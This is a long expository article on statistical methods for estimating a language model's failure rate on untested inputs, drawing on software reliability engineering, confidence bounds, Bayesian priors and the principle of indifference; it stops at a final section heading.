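# Estimating a Model's Failure Rate on Untested Inputs and Representing Ignorance About It

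## What is the failure rate on untested inputs?

The failure rate of an AI model is the probability that it fails on an input drawn at random from those it receives in use. Developers can't test a model on all of those inputs beforehand, so they test it on a small sample and estimate the failure rate on the rest. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the sample resembles the untested inputs. The problem is older than AI. Before anyone relied on software for nuclear reactor protection or aircraft control, the engineers who built it had to judge how often it would fail. Their field, software reliability engineering, supplies much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to language models. Statisticians and philosophers of probability have worked on the related problem of how to express very limited evidence in numbers. A probability of 1% may be based on ten thousand tests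 or on a guess, and the number alone doesn't show which.

### Inputs, failures and users

An *input* is one complete task for the model: a prompt, a conversation so far, or a job for an agent (a model that acts through software tools). Reliability engineers call this a "demand". The assessor has to decide where an input starts and stops. For example, a support model may need several turns to settle a billing dispute. The assessor must then also decide what the model forgets between conversations and how to score a dispute if the customer gives up halfway (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*).

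A *failure* is an output that breaks a stated requirement. The *grader*, also called an oracle or judge, is the person, program or model that decides whether it does. Traditional software has a specification to check against. Language models have none, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, observe, so testers tend to count factual errors or departures from an expert's answer. That leaves real choices open. A model that declines a hard question has failed a user who needed an answer, and may have done exactly what a more cautious user wanted. (Graders also make mistakes, which a later section takes up. Here the grader is always right.)

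The *use distribution* is how often each input, or kind of input, occurs in real use; software engineers call it the operational profile. The *test distribution* is how often each occurs among the tests. Write u(x) for the frequency of input x in use and f(x) for the chance that the model fails on x. The failure rate p is then

p = Σ u(x) × f(x), summed over every possible input x.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a machine-learnt model's failure probability by the same sum. The work concerns a neural network that detects No Entry signs for taxiing aircraft.

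Suppose a model can only ever receive five inputs, and that households and accountants both use it.

| Input | Chance of failing | Share of household use | Share of accountants' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this email | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Translate this letter | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Explain this bill | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Redraft this contract | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| Calculate this tax refund | 100% | 1% | 20% |

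For households the sum is 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1, or 1.7%. For accountants it is 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 1, or 24.4%. The model is the same in both cases, and both figures are equally valid as its failure rate. If households make up 90% of the traffic and accountants the rest, the overall failure rate in the developer's logs will be about 4%, which matches neither group's rate.

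Zhao's main contention is that an assessment of a language model has to name the users, the conditions and the kind of failure it covers. As in the toy example, the failure rate calculated from real scores depends on the mix of tasks. In the evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o got 90.9% right on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Its failure rate in use would be about 16% if four in five tasks resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, and about 38% if those proportions were reversed. Nobody has measured which mix, if either, matches a real group of users.

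Users can also phrase a request such as "Explain this bill" in thousands of ways, and the model may fail more often on some than on others. Zhao therefore splits u(x) into two factors, how often a task comes up and how often users put it in each form. Sclar and colleagues, whose experiment Zhao cites, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points by changing only the format of the prompt. To turn their result into a failure rate, we would need to know how often people type each format.

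The failure rate on *untested* inputs is the same sum, taken over only those inputs and divided by their share of total use. Suppose a tester has tried the email, the letter and the bill, which cover 95% of household use, and found a failure rate of about 0.3%. The rate on the two remaining inputs is 28%. With a real model, the tested inputs usually make up so little of total use that the overall rate and the untested rate are nearly equal. The tested rate can still be far below the untested rate, as it is here, if the tests all come from the easy inputs.

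### Which inputs will come, and which of them fail

A conventional program does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same state. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that it still makes sense to talk about its *probability* of failing because two kinds of ignorance remain. Nobody can predict exactly which inputs will arrive, and nobody knows which untested inputs would cause a failure. If engineers knew which inputs would cause a failure, they could use that knowledge to repair the fault.

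Each test can reduce our ignorance about the "chance of failing" column in the table above, but testing can't make the next request more predictable. A household user who knew every value in the table would still face a 1.7% risk on the next request, because that risk comes from not knowing what the request will be. Statisticians call the unpredictability of the next input aleatory uncertainty and the gaps in our knowledge of the model epistemic uncertainty.

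Pai assumes that a model always gives the same response to the same input. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so f(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a model that passes a test on an input may still fail on it later. For example, a model that fails on the contract in the table one time in ten will pass a single test on it 90% of the time and ten tests in a row 35% of the time.

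Two papers on agents measure consistency across repeated runs separately from average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines "outcome consistency" as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails on repeated attempts at one task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Consistency can differ even when average success rates are the same. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical work at the US standards institute, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to a given question varied less from run to run on the table problems than on the logic problems.

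A model that always passes 83 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 17 has a pass^5 of 83%, while a model that passes every task with probability 0.83 on each attempt has a pass^5 of about 39%. Both have a failure rate of 17% on a random task, but a user who can check the output and try again is much better off with the second model.

### A rate, a count and a clean run

Someone who asks how often a model will fail may want the long-run failure rate p. But a hospital with 1,000 untested records to summarise may only care how many of those summaries will be wrong, and the operator of a safety system may want the probability of no failures in the next N inputs.

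The hospital's number describes a fixed set of 1,000 records. If the hospital runs the model on all of them and checks every summary, no uncertainty about that batch remains, but p is still uncertain because the next batch will contain other records. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the particular questions in a test set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Its intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the test set could have contained different questions, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalized accuracy.

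For the operator, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the standard definition of software reliability, which is the probability of no failure over a stated number N of future tasks. This probability is 1 − p when N = 1, and (1 − p)^N for larger N if inputs arrive independently and p is known. They apply the definition only to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory or tool use can make one task's outcome affect the next.

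If p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of no failures is about 37%. The chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. If p is instead unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, the average failure rate is still 0.001, but the chance of no failures rises to about 57% (half of 100% plus half of 13.5%). So to work out the chance of no failures, one needs to know how uncertain the estimate of p is, as well as the estimate itself.

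### Why a count of faults is not a rate

Many tests are not designed to estimate p. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which is meant to find failures so that developers can remove their causes, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as though it were already in service to judge whether the risk is low enough. Debug testing is like driving lessons, where the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly, and acceptance testing is like the driving exam.

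A tester looking for faults in the toy model would go directly to the tax refund and make it fail on the first attempt. This is good debugging, but it doesn't show whether the failure rate is 1.7%, as it is for households, or 24.4%, as it is for accountants. Running all five inputs equally often gives an expected failure rate of 22.4%, which is close to the accountants' rate only by coincidence and far too high for households. Zhao places benchmarks built from deliberately hard tasks closer to debugging than to acceptance testing.

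Fault-hunting results can still contribute to an estimate if the tester knows the test distribution. The tester weights each result by the input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in testing. For households, the tax refund makes up 1% of use and 20% of the equal-share tests, so a failure on it counts as 0.05 of a failure. With all five inputs weighted this way, the expected estimate is again 1.7%. This method, called importance sampling, fails for inputs that occur in use but never in the tests, because they have no results to weight.

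The best-known evidence that faults differ enormously in how much they matter comes from IBM. Ed Adams went through every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, sorted the faults by how long one user would typically wait to meet each of them:

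| Average years of use before a fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each class's share of faults divided by its waiting time, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The two classes with the shortest waiting times contain 1.4% of the faults but cause more than half of the failures, while the class with the longest contains a third of the faults and causes less than 1% of the failures. A fault with a 5,000-year waiting time is found only because many people run the software; across 5,000 installations, it would surface about once a year.

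Mills, Dyer and Linger concluded in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (1987) that a team could remove over 60% of the errors in such a product and lower its failure rate by less than 3%. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Cobb and Mills calculated that testing by sampled use lengthens the time between failures about 21 times as effectively as testing every path through the code. Unlike the table, that figure depends on their assumption that path-by-path testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a common one.

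A list of 200 prompts that break a language model, like a list of 200 bugs, shows that f(x) is above zero for 200 values of x but gives no information about u(x).

### Starting beliefs about an unknown rate

Since p is unknown, an assessor may describe it with a probability distribution. The assessor's distribution before seeing the test results is the *prior*, and Bayes' rule combines it with those results to give the *posterior*. Beta distributions are convenient priors because they work like adding imaginary earlier tests to the real ones. An assessor who imagines two failures and two passes starts by giving the next input a 50% chance of failing. If three of ten real tests then fail, the combined total is five failures in fourteen tests, and the next input's chance of failing becomes 36%.

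But why two and two? If nothing in the evidence favours that prior over its neighbours, the assessor can keep a *set of priors*, also called a credal set. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten tosses of a coin and three heads, and the numbers carry over directly if heads stands for failure. Let the imaginary failures be anything from one to three, and the imaginary passes likewise. Before any testing, the probability that the next input fails runs from 1/4 to 3/4. These are its *lower probability* and *upper probability*, the smallest and largest values that any member of the set gives it. After the ten tests they are 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, an arithmetical slip.)

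The range from 29% to 43% covers only the disagreement among the priors, so it is not a margin of error. Each posterior also leaves some uncertainty about p. The posterior from the two-and-two prior, for example, has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Using ten tested inputs as evidence about an untested eleventh also requires assuming that the inputs are alike in some way. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of passes and failures doesn't depend on their order.

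## How low a failure rate can passed tests support?

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the use distribution and runs the model once on each, and a grader who makes no mistakes passes every output. The observed failure rate is 0%, but a model that occasionally fails could easily have produced the same result. The tester can calculate how high the true failure rate p would have to be for n passes out of n to be surprising.

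As before, a model with failure rate p gets through all n inputs with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would have given the clean run only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tests, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
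|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

So 1,000 passes support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, or one failure in 333 inputs. A claim of at most one in a million needs about three million passes (2,995,731). For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that a tester who applies this method to many models will get a bound at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that probability requires a prior.

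The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, because each test is a fresh draw from the same distribution as real use. A thousand passes support a bound of 0.3% whether the model could receive ten thousand different inputs or a trillion. But the bound covers only the overall rate, so a rare kind of request could still fail every time. Passing every test is also hard. Even a model with a failure rate of 0.1%, a third of the bound, has only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 inputs without a failure, so a tester who hopes to claim 0.3% should expect some failures.

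### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the tester looks for the value of p that would give k or fewer failures a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean run. In 1,000 tests, one failure raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%, two raise it to 0.63%, and ten raise it to 1.69%. (Statistical software often gives a two-sided interval instead, with 2.5% on each side. Its upper end after 1,000 passes is 0.37%.)

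A low failure rate can still be supported after a few tests fail, but it takes more tests. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, tabulates how many tests are needed to be 99% sure that a failure rate is below 0.1%. It takes 4,602 tests if none fail, 6,635 if one fails and 18,778 if nine fail. Nine failures in 18,778 tests is an observed rate of about 0.05%, half the claimed limit.

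Those figures come from a Bayesian calculation. A tester who uses the Clopper–Pearson bound needs one more test in each case and also has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose the tester plans to stop after 4,603 tests if the model passes them all, but to continue to 6,636 if it fails one, and to accept it if it doesn't fail again. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% will then be accepted about 1.6% of the time, instead of the intended 1%.

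The arithmetic also assumes that the developer does not change the model. Retraining it to fix a failure produces a new model, and the old passes no longer count in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that a bad fix can make a conventional program less reliable by any amount. They thought the only way to become confident that a fix had added no new fault was to run the program for a long time without seeing one.

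### A fixed pool of inputs

Sometimes the inputs form a fixed list. Suppose a firm has 10,000 documents to process, and its model always does the same thing with the same document. The firm tests 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and none fail. If F of the 10,000 are documents on which the model fails, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

C(10,000 − F, 1,000) / C(10,000, 1,000).

This probability is close to 0.9^F, because each failing document has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. It is 5.2% for F = 28 and 4.7% for F = 29. So at 95% confidence, as many as 28 of the 9,000 untested documents, or 0.31%, may be failing ones.

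The ordinary bound of 0.299% gives about 30 failing documents in a pool of 10,000, so knowing the pool's size hardly helps here. It helps more as the sample grows. After 5,000 clean tests, up to four failing documents may remain. Even after 9,000, one may remain, because a single failing document has a 10% chance of being among the 1,000 untested ones.

### Adding a prior

Write a for the number of imagined failures in a Beta prior and b for the number of imagined passes. After k failures in n real tests, the posterior is again a Beta distribution, with mean

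(k + a) / (n + a + b).

With no failures, k is zero and the whole numerator comes from the prior. Here are three priors after 1,000 passes:

| Prior | Mean before testing | Mean after 1,000 passes | 95% of the posterior lies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 0.100% | 0.299% |
| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = ½) | 50% | 0.050% | 0.192% |
| Confident (a = 1, b = 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.027% |

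The uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (the next section discusses whether that expresses ignorance). The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Both start with a mean of 50%, but after a thousand passes the mean under the uniform prior is twice the mean under the Jeffreys prior. If ten of the thousand tests had failed, the two means would have been 1.10% and 1.05%. The confident assessor's prior carries as much weight as 10,000 earlier tests, so 1,000 real ones make little difference.

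The uniform prior gives almost the same upper bound as the exact formula because its imagined pass counts as one extra real pass. Littlewood and Strigini therefore needed 4,602 passes where the exact formula requires 4,603. But anyone who accepts the prior can say that p is below 0.299% with 95% probability.

The posterior also gives the chance of no failures in the next N inputs. With a uniform prior and n passes, it is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). Littlewood and Strigini calculated it for 4,602 passes, enough to make them 99% sure that the failure rate was below 0.1%. The chance of no failures was 99% over the next 46 inputs, 90% over the next 500 and 82% over the next 1,000. Over the next 4,602, it is about 50%.

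The estimates above treat the inputs as a single stream. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) derived Bayesian formulas for estimating the failure rate after every test has passed. The formulas take the distribution of inputs into account without requiring every input to be equally likely, and an assessor can adjust the estimate when assumptions about that distribution change.

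A simplified example shows why that matters. Suppose a model passes 950 tests on everyday requests and 50 on legal ones, and the assessor gives each kind its own uniform prior. The mean failure rates are then 1/952 (0.11%) for everyday requests and 1/52 (1.9%) for legal ones. If legal requests make up 5% of use, the weighted average is 0.20%. If they grow to half of use, it rises to 1.0%, although the test results haven't changed. An assessor who pooled all 1,000 passes under one uniform prior would have said 0.10% in both cases. (Part of the gap comes from the priors: two kinds of request bring two imagined failures where the pooled estimate has one.)

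### Why testing alone can't establish one failure in a billion

The best-known reliability requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. As Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993, this is less strict than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems that could fail.

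In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years. Even then, the testers would have seen only one failure, too few for a precise estimate.

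Testers can shorten the test for some systems by running inputs faster than they arrive in use. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years, and with one input a month it falls to 16 days. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can do little to speed up its tests. Butler and Finelli added that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

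Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from debugging records. Engineers can plot how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the curve to the rate they want. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. Just finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Redundancy can lower a system's failure rate, but how much depends on how often the redundant parts fail together, which is hard to measure when such failures are very rare. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs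 and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as independence implies, yet a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by considering how much evidence a failure-free run provides. If an assessor with no prior opinion sees a system run for some time without failing, they should give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, that assessor must first see a billion failure-free hours. With much less testing, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the prior. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours must already believe the median is close to a million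 hours to conclude that it is a million.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify so strong a prior. One candidate is the track record of a development method. If a method has met its target in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor starts from a uniform prior, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of missing the target next time is still one in twelve. Formal proofs are also limited as evidence, because they can contain errors and because they apply to a mathematical description of the program, which may not match the real product or its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

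Later writers often cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the testing budget. By then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted.

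Language models that answer short prompts are closer to Butler and Finelli's slow systems than to flight controls. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, so running three million prompts is manageable. Collecting three million prompts that match real use and grading every answer correctly is much harder. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

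### Error bars on language model benchmarks

Many published evaluations of language models use a few hundred questions or fewer, and for years most came without any error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (this is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the Miller of the 1992 paper), proposed treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger unseen population. For pass-or-fail questions with an observed pass rate s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval is s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (Related questions need a larger standard error, for reasons that a later section covers.)

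The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when failures are rare. If every test passes, s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. After one failure in 1,000 tests, it runs from −0.10% to 0.30%, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval reaches 0.56%. The normal approximation's upper limit after one failure is lower than the 0.37% that Clopper–Pearson gives after no failures.

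Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 benchmarks. They built intervals for every benchmark by several methods and counted how many contained the true pass rate, then repeated the whole exercise five times.

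At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short. The Wilson interval and a Beta posterior with a uniform prior came close to their stated levels even on small benchmarks. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. After 1,000 passes, it runs from 0% to 0.38%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both methods to Clopper–Pearson, which tends to give intervals wider than necessary. That preference is reasonable for comparing models, but someone making a safety claim may want Clopper–Pearson's guarantee of at least the stated coverage.

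The 92.5% is an average over good, bad and mediocre models, and the shortfall is much larger for a reliable one. A model with a true failure rate of 1% gets every question right on a 100-question benchmark 37% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width that misses the true rate. Overall, the approximation's 95% interval contains this model's true rate only about 63% of the time.

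Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions and deliberately avoid naming a cutoff. For rare failures, the approximation should be judged by the expected number of failures, not the number of questions. A model that fails on one in 10,000 inputs, tested on 10,000 questions, gives the same 63%, because the expected number of failures is again one.

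A perfect score on a small benchmark supports only a weak claim. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test of mathematical reasoning, has 15 problems. If a model solves all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for problems of the same kind is still 18%. For a perfect score on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the bound is 0.6%. Good test questions can also be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 contracts, labelled by law students and checked by attorneys, that cost an estimated $2 million. At that price per document, the three million tests needed to support a failure rate below one in a million would cost about $12 billion.

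## What does indifference between untested cases imply?

The usual argument for using a uniform prior when an assessor knows nothing about a model's failure rate is the *principle of indifference*: if we have no reason to favour any of several alternatives, we should give them equal probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), John Maynard Keynes coined the name in 1921, although he was critical of the principle. Laplace had used the same idea a century earlier to define an event's probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of "equally possible" ones. Critics suspect that this definition is circular, because it is hard to say what "equally possible" means if not "equally probable".

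A tester also has to decide whether to treat all patterns of passes and failures as equally likely, or all numbers of failures. The two choices lead to very different predictions.

### Equal patterns or equal counts

If a pool has three inputs, A, B and C, and the model always does the same thing with the same input, there are eight possible patterns of passes and failures. With *equal patterns*, the assessor gives each pattern a probability of 1/8. With *equal counts*, the assessor gives each possible number of failures (0, 1, 2 or 3) a probability of 1/4, and divides that probability equally among the patterns with that many failures.

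| Failures among the three inputs | Number of patterns | Probability of each pattern, equal patterns | Probability of each pattern, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Now suppose A and B pass. Two patterns remain, one where C passes and one where C is the only failure. If all patterns were equally likely before testing, each of these two had probability 1/8, so C fails with probability 1/2. If all failure counts were equally likely, the two patterns had probabilities 1/4 and 1/12, so C fails with probability (1/12) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 1/4. If A and B had both failed, C's chance of failing would still be 1/2 with equally likely patterns, but 3/4 with equally likely counts.

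The same reasoning works for any number of tests. Suppose the tester has run n inputs and one remains. Exactly two patterns fit the results so far, one in which the model passes the last input and one in which it fails. If all patterns were equally likely at the start, these two still are, so the model fails the last input with probability 1/2, even if it has passed ten thousand tests.

With equal counts, the n + 1 inputs can contain anything from 0 to n + 1 failures, and each count j divides its share among C(n + 1, j) patterns. If k of the n tests failed, the odds of the last input failing rather than passing are

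C(n + 1, k) : C(n + 1, k + 1) = (k + 1) : (n + 1 − k).

The two sides on the right add up to n + 2, so the last input fails with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. It gives the same answer no matter how many other untested inputs the pool contains, and it matches the previous section's posterior mean from a uniform prior. After ten passes, the next input fails with probability 1/12, or 8.3%.

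Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, compared the same two assignments. He imagined an observer who has examined 100 of 101 individuals for some property. If all patterns are equally probable, the last individual has the property with probability 1/2, whether 100, 50 or none of the others had it. Carnap rejected this as a rule "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He preferred to treat all counts as equally probable because this leads to sensible predictions. He did not base this choice on the principle of indifference, which he thought led to contradictions.

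Assuming that every pattern of passes and failures is equally likely implies a very firm opinion about the failure rate, even though it may look like the more modest assumption, because it amounts to tossing a fair coin for every input. Before anyone had run a test, there would be a 96% chance of between 4,900 and 5,100 failures in a pool of 10,000 inputs.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* of machine learning are also based on treating all patterns as equally likely. David Wolpert's 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* compares algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training data. A learning algorithm here is any fixed rule that predicts the remaining cases from known examples, including a tester's rule for predicting failures.

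Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of bowl, and a taster has tried six of them. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which makes four combinations. Any prediction about them is entirely right for one combination, entirely wrong for another and half right for the remaining two. If the four are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the two untried bowls. Under the same assumption, a tester who predicts failures because the first six inputs passed will do as well on average as one who predicts more passes.

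Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by treating each whole problem as a single input to a larger one. Suppose a tester knew every input on which the last fifty models failed. If all combinations of results across models were equally likely, that knowledge wouldn't help predict the fifty-first model's failures.

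These results depend on averaging over all possible sets of correct answers with equal weight. The standard reply, given by Rao and colleagues in 1995, is that equal weights describe a universe where learning is impossible, so every algorithm does equally badly there. Wolpert answered that an unequal weighting could just as easily favour a rival algorithm, and that neither algorithm has the advantage on average over all weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average in turn gives every weighting equal weight, without justification. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert described the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results and said that the theorems are not an argument for it.

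Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that needs no averaging. For any algorithm that uses only the data, there is a situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. A prediction about untested inputs therefore always rests on an assumption that the test results didn't provide.

This result and the previous section's bound for a fixed pool are both correct, though they can seem to conflict. In that section, 1,000 passes from a pool of 10,000 documents supported 95% confidence that at most 28 of the other 9,000 would fail. An assessor who starts by treating all patterns as equally likely would expect 4,500 of them to fail. The bound works for every pattern because, if 29 or more documents fail, a random sample of 1,000 will rarely miss them all. If all patterns are equally likely, a clean sample of that size has a probability of about 1 in 10^301, and an assessor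 who saw one anyway would have to attribute it to luck. Wolpert calls guarantees like this bound "backwards", because they average over samples that the tester might have drawn, even though the tester knows which one was drawn.

To get useful predictions, we have to start by favouring some patterns over others. Ebtekar and colleagues favour patterns that a short program could produce using the information the predictor already has. "Every input passes" then starts with far more weight than a typical irregular pattern. Wolpert had said that earlier proposals of this kind simply assume a particular prior, and Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the starting bias can't come from the data.

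### The answer depends on the description

The rule of succession does learn from tests, but its answer depends on how the tester sorts the results. Suppose the grader separates mild failures from severe ones, so that each test has three possible results. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, give the general form of the rule. If result j has occurred n_j times in n tests, the probability that it occurs next is

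(n_j + k_j) / (n + k),

where k_j is the number of imagined earlier results of kind j and k is their total.

With one imagined result of each kind, ten passes give a 1/13 chance of a mild failure and a 1/13 chance of a severe one. The total chance of failure is 2/13, or 15.4%, nearly twice the 1/12 that the same ten tests gave before. If the grader used ten categories of failure, the total would be 10/21, or 48%.

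Carnap pointed out that Laplace's rule leads to contradictions when applied to different properties. In his own version, a property starts with a probability proportional to the number of categories it covers, so the result still depends on how cases are categorized, but explicitly. Suppose the tester also records whether each prompt is long or short. There are now four categories (long pass, short pass, long failure and short failure), and failure covers two of them. After ten passes, the chance of failure is 2/14, or 14.3%, even if a prompt's length has nothing to do with whether the model fails.

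Kließ and Paris (2018), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, study a requirement that rules this out. They call it language invariance: it must be possible to add vocabulary without changing the probabilities already assigned. An assessor can meet it here by splitting the one imagined failure into half a mild failure and half a severe one, which brings the total back to 1/12. But then a pass starts out twice as likely as a mild failure, and the principle of indifference can't explain why. (A later section covers sets of priors that give the same answer however the tester sorts the results.)

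Continuous quantities raise the same problem. In *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen (1989) describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and asks how probable it is that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we could also describe the cubes by face area, which can be up to 4 cm², or by volume, which can be up to 8 cm³. If every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4, and if every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8.

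Engineers often quote the average number of inputs per failure, 1/p, instead of the failure rate p. Suppose they are sure that p lies between 0.1% and 10%, so that failures come once in every 10 to 1,000 inputs on average. The probability that p is at most 1% is then 1/11 if every rate in the range is equally likely, but 10/11 if every number of inputs per failure is equally likely.

The two answers get closer as the model passes more tests. After 100 passes they are about 60% and 98%, and after 1,000 both are above 99.9%. A thousand tests is a lot for detecting a failure rate of 1%, but it would do little to settle a similar disagreement about whether p is below one in a million.

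Indifference does sometimes give accurate predictions. In the eighteenth century, Buffon considered a needle dropped onto a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. He treated every distance from the nearest line and every angle as equally likely, and calculated that the needle would cross a line with probability 1/π, which agrees well with experiments. Van Fraassen nevertheless concludes that neither the principle of indifference nor any other purely logical argument can pick out a unique probability. Shackel (2007) came to a similar view in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. He judged that Jaynes and Marinoff had both failed to resolve a geometric version of the cube problem, and that the paradox still refutes the general principle.

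### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

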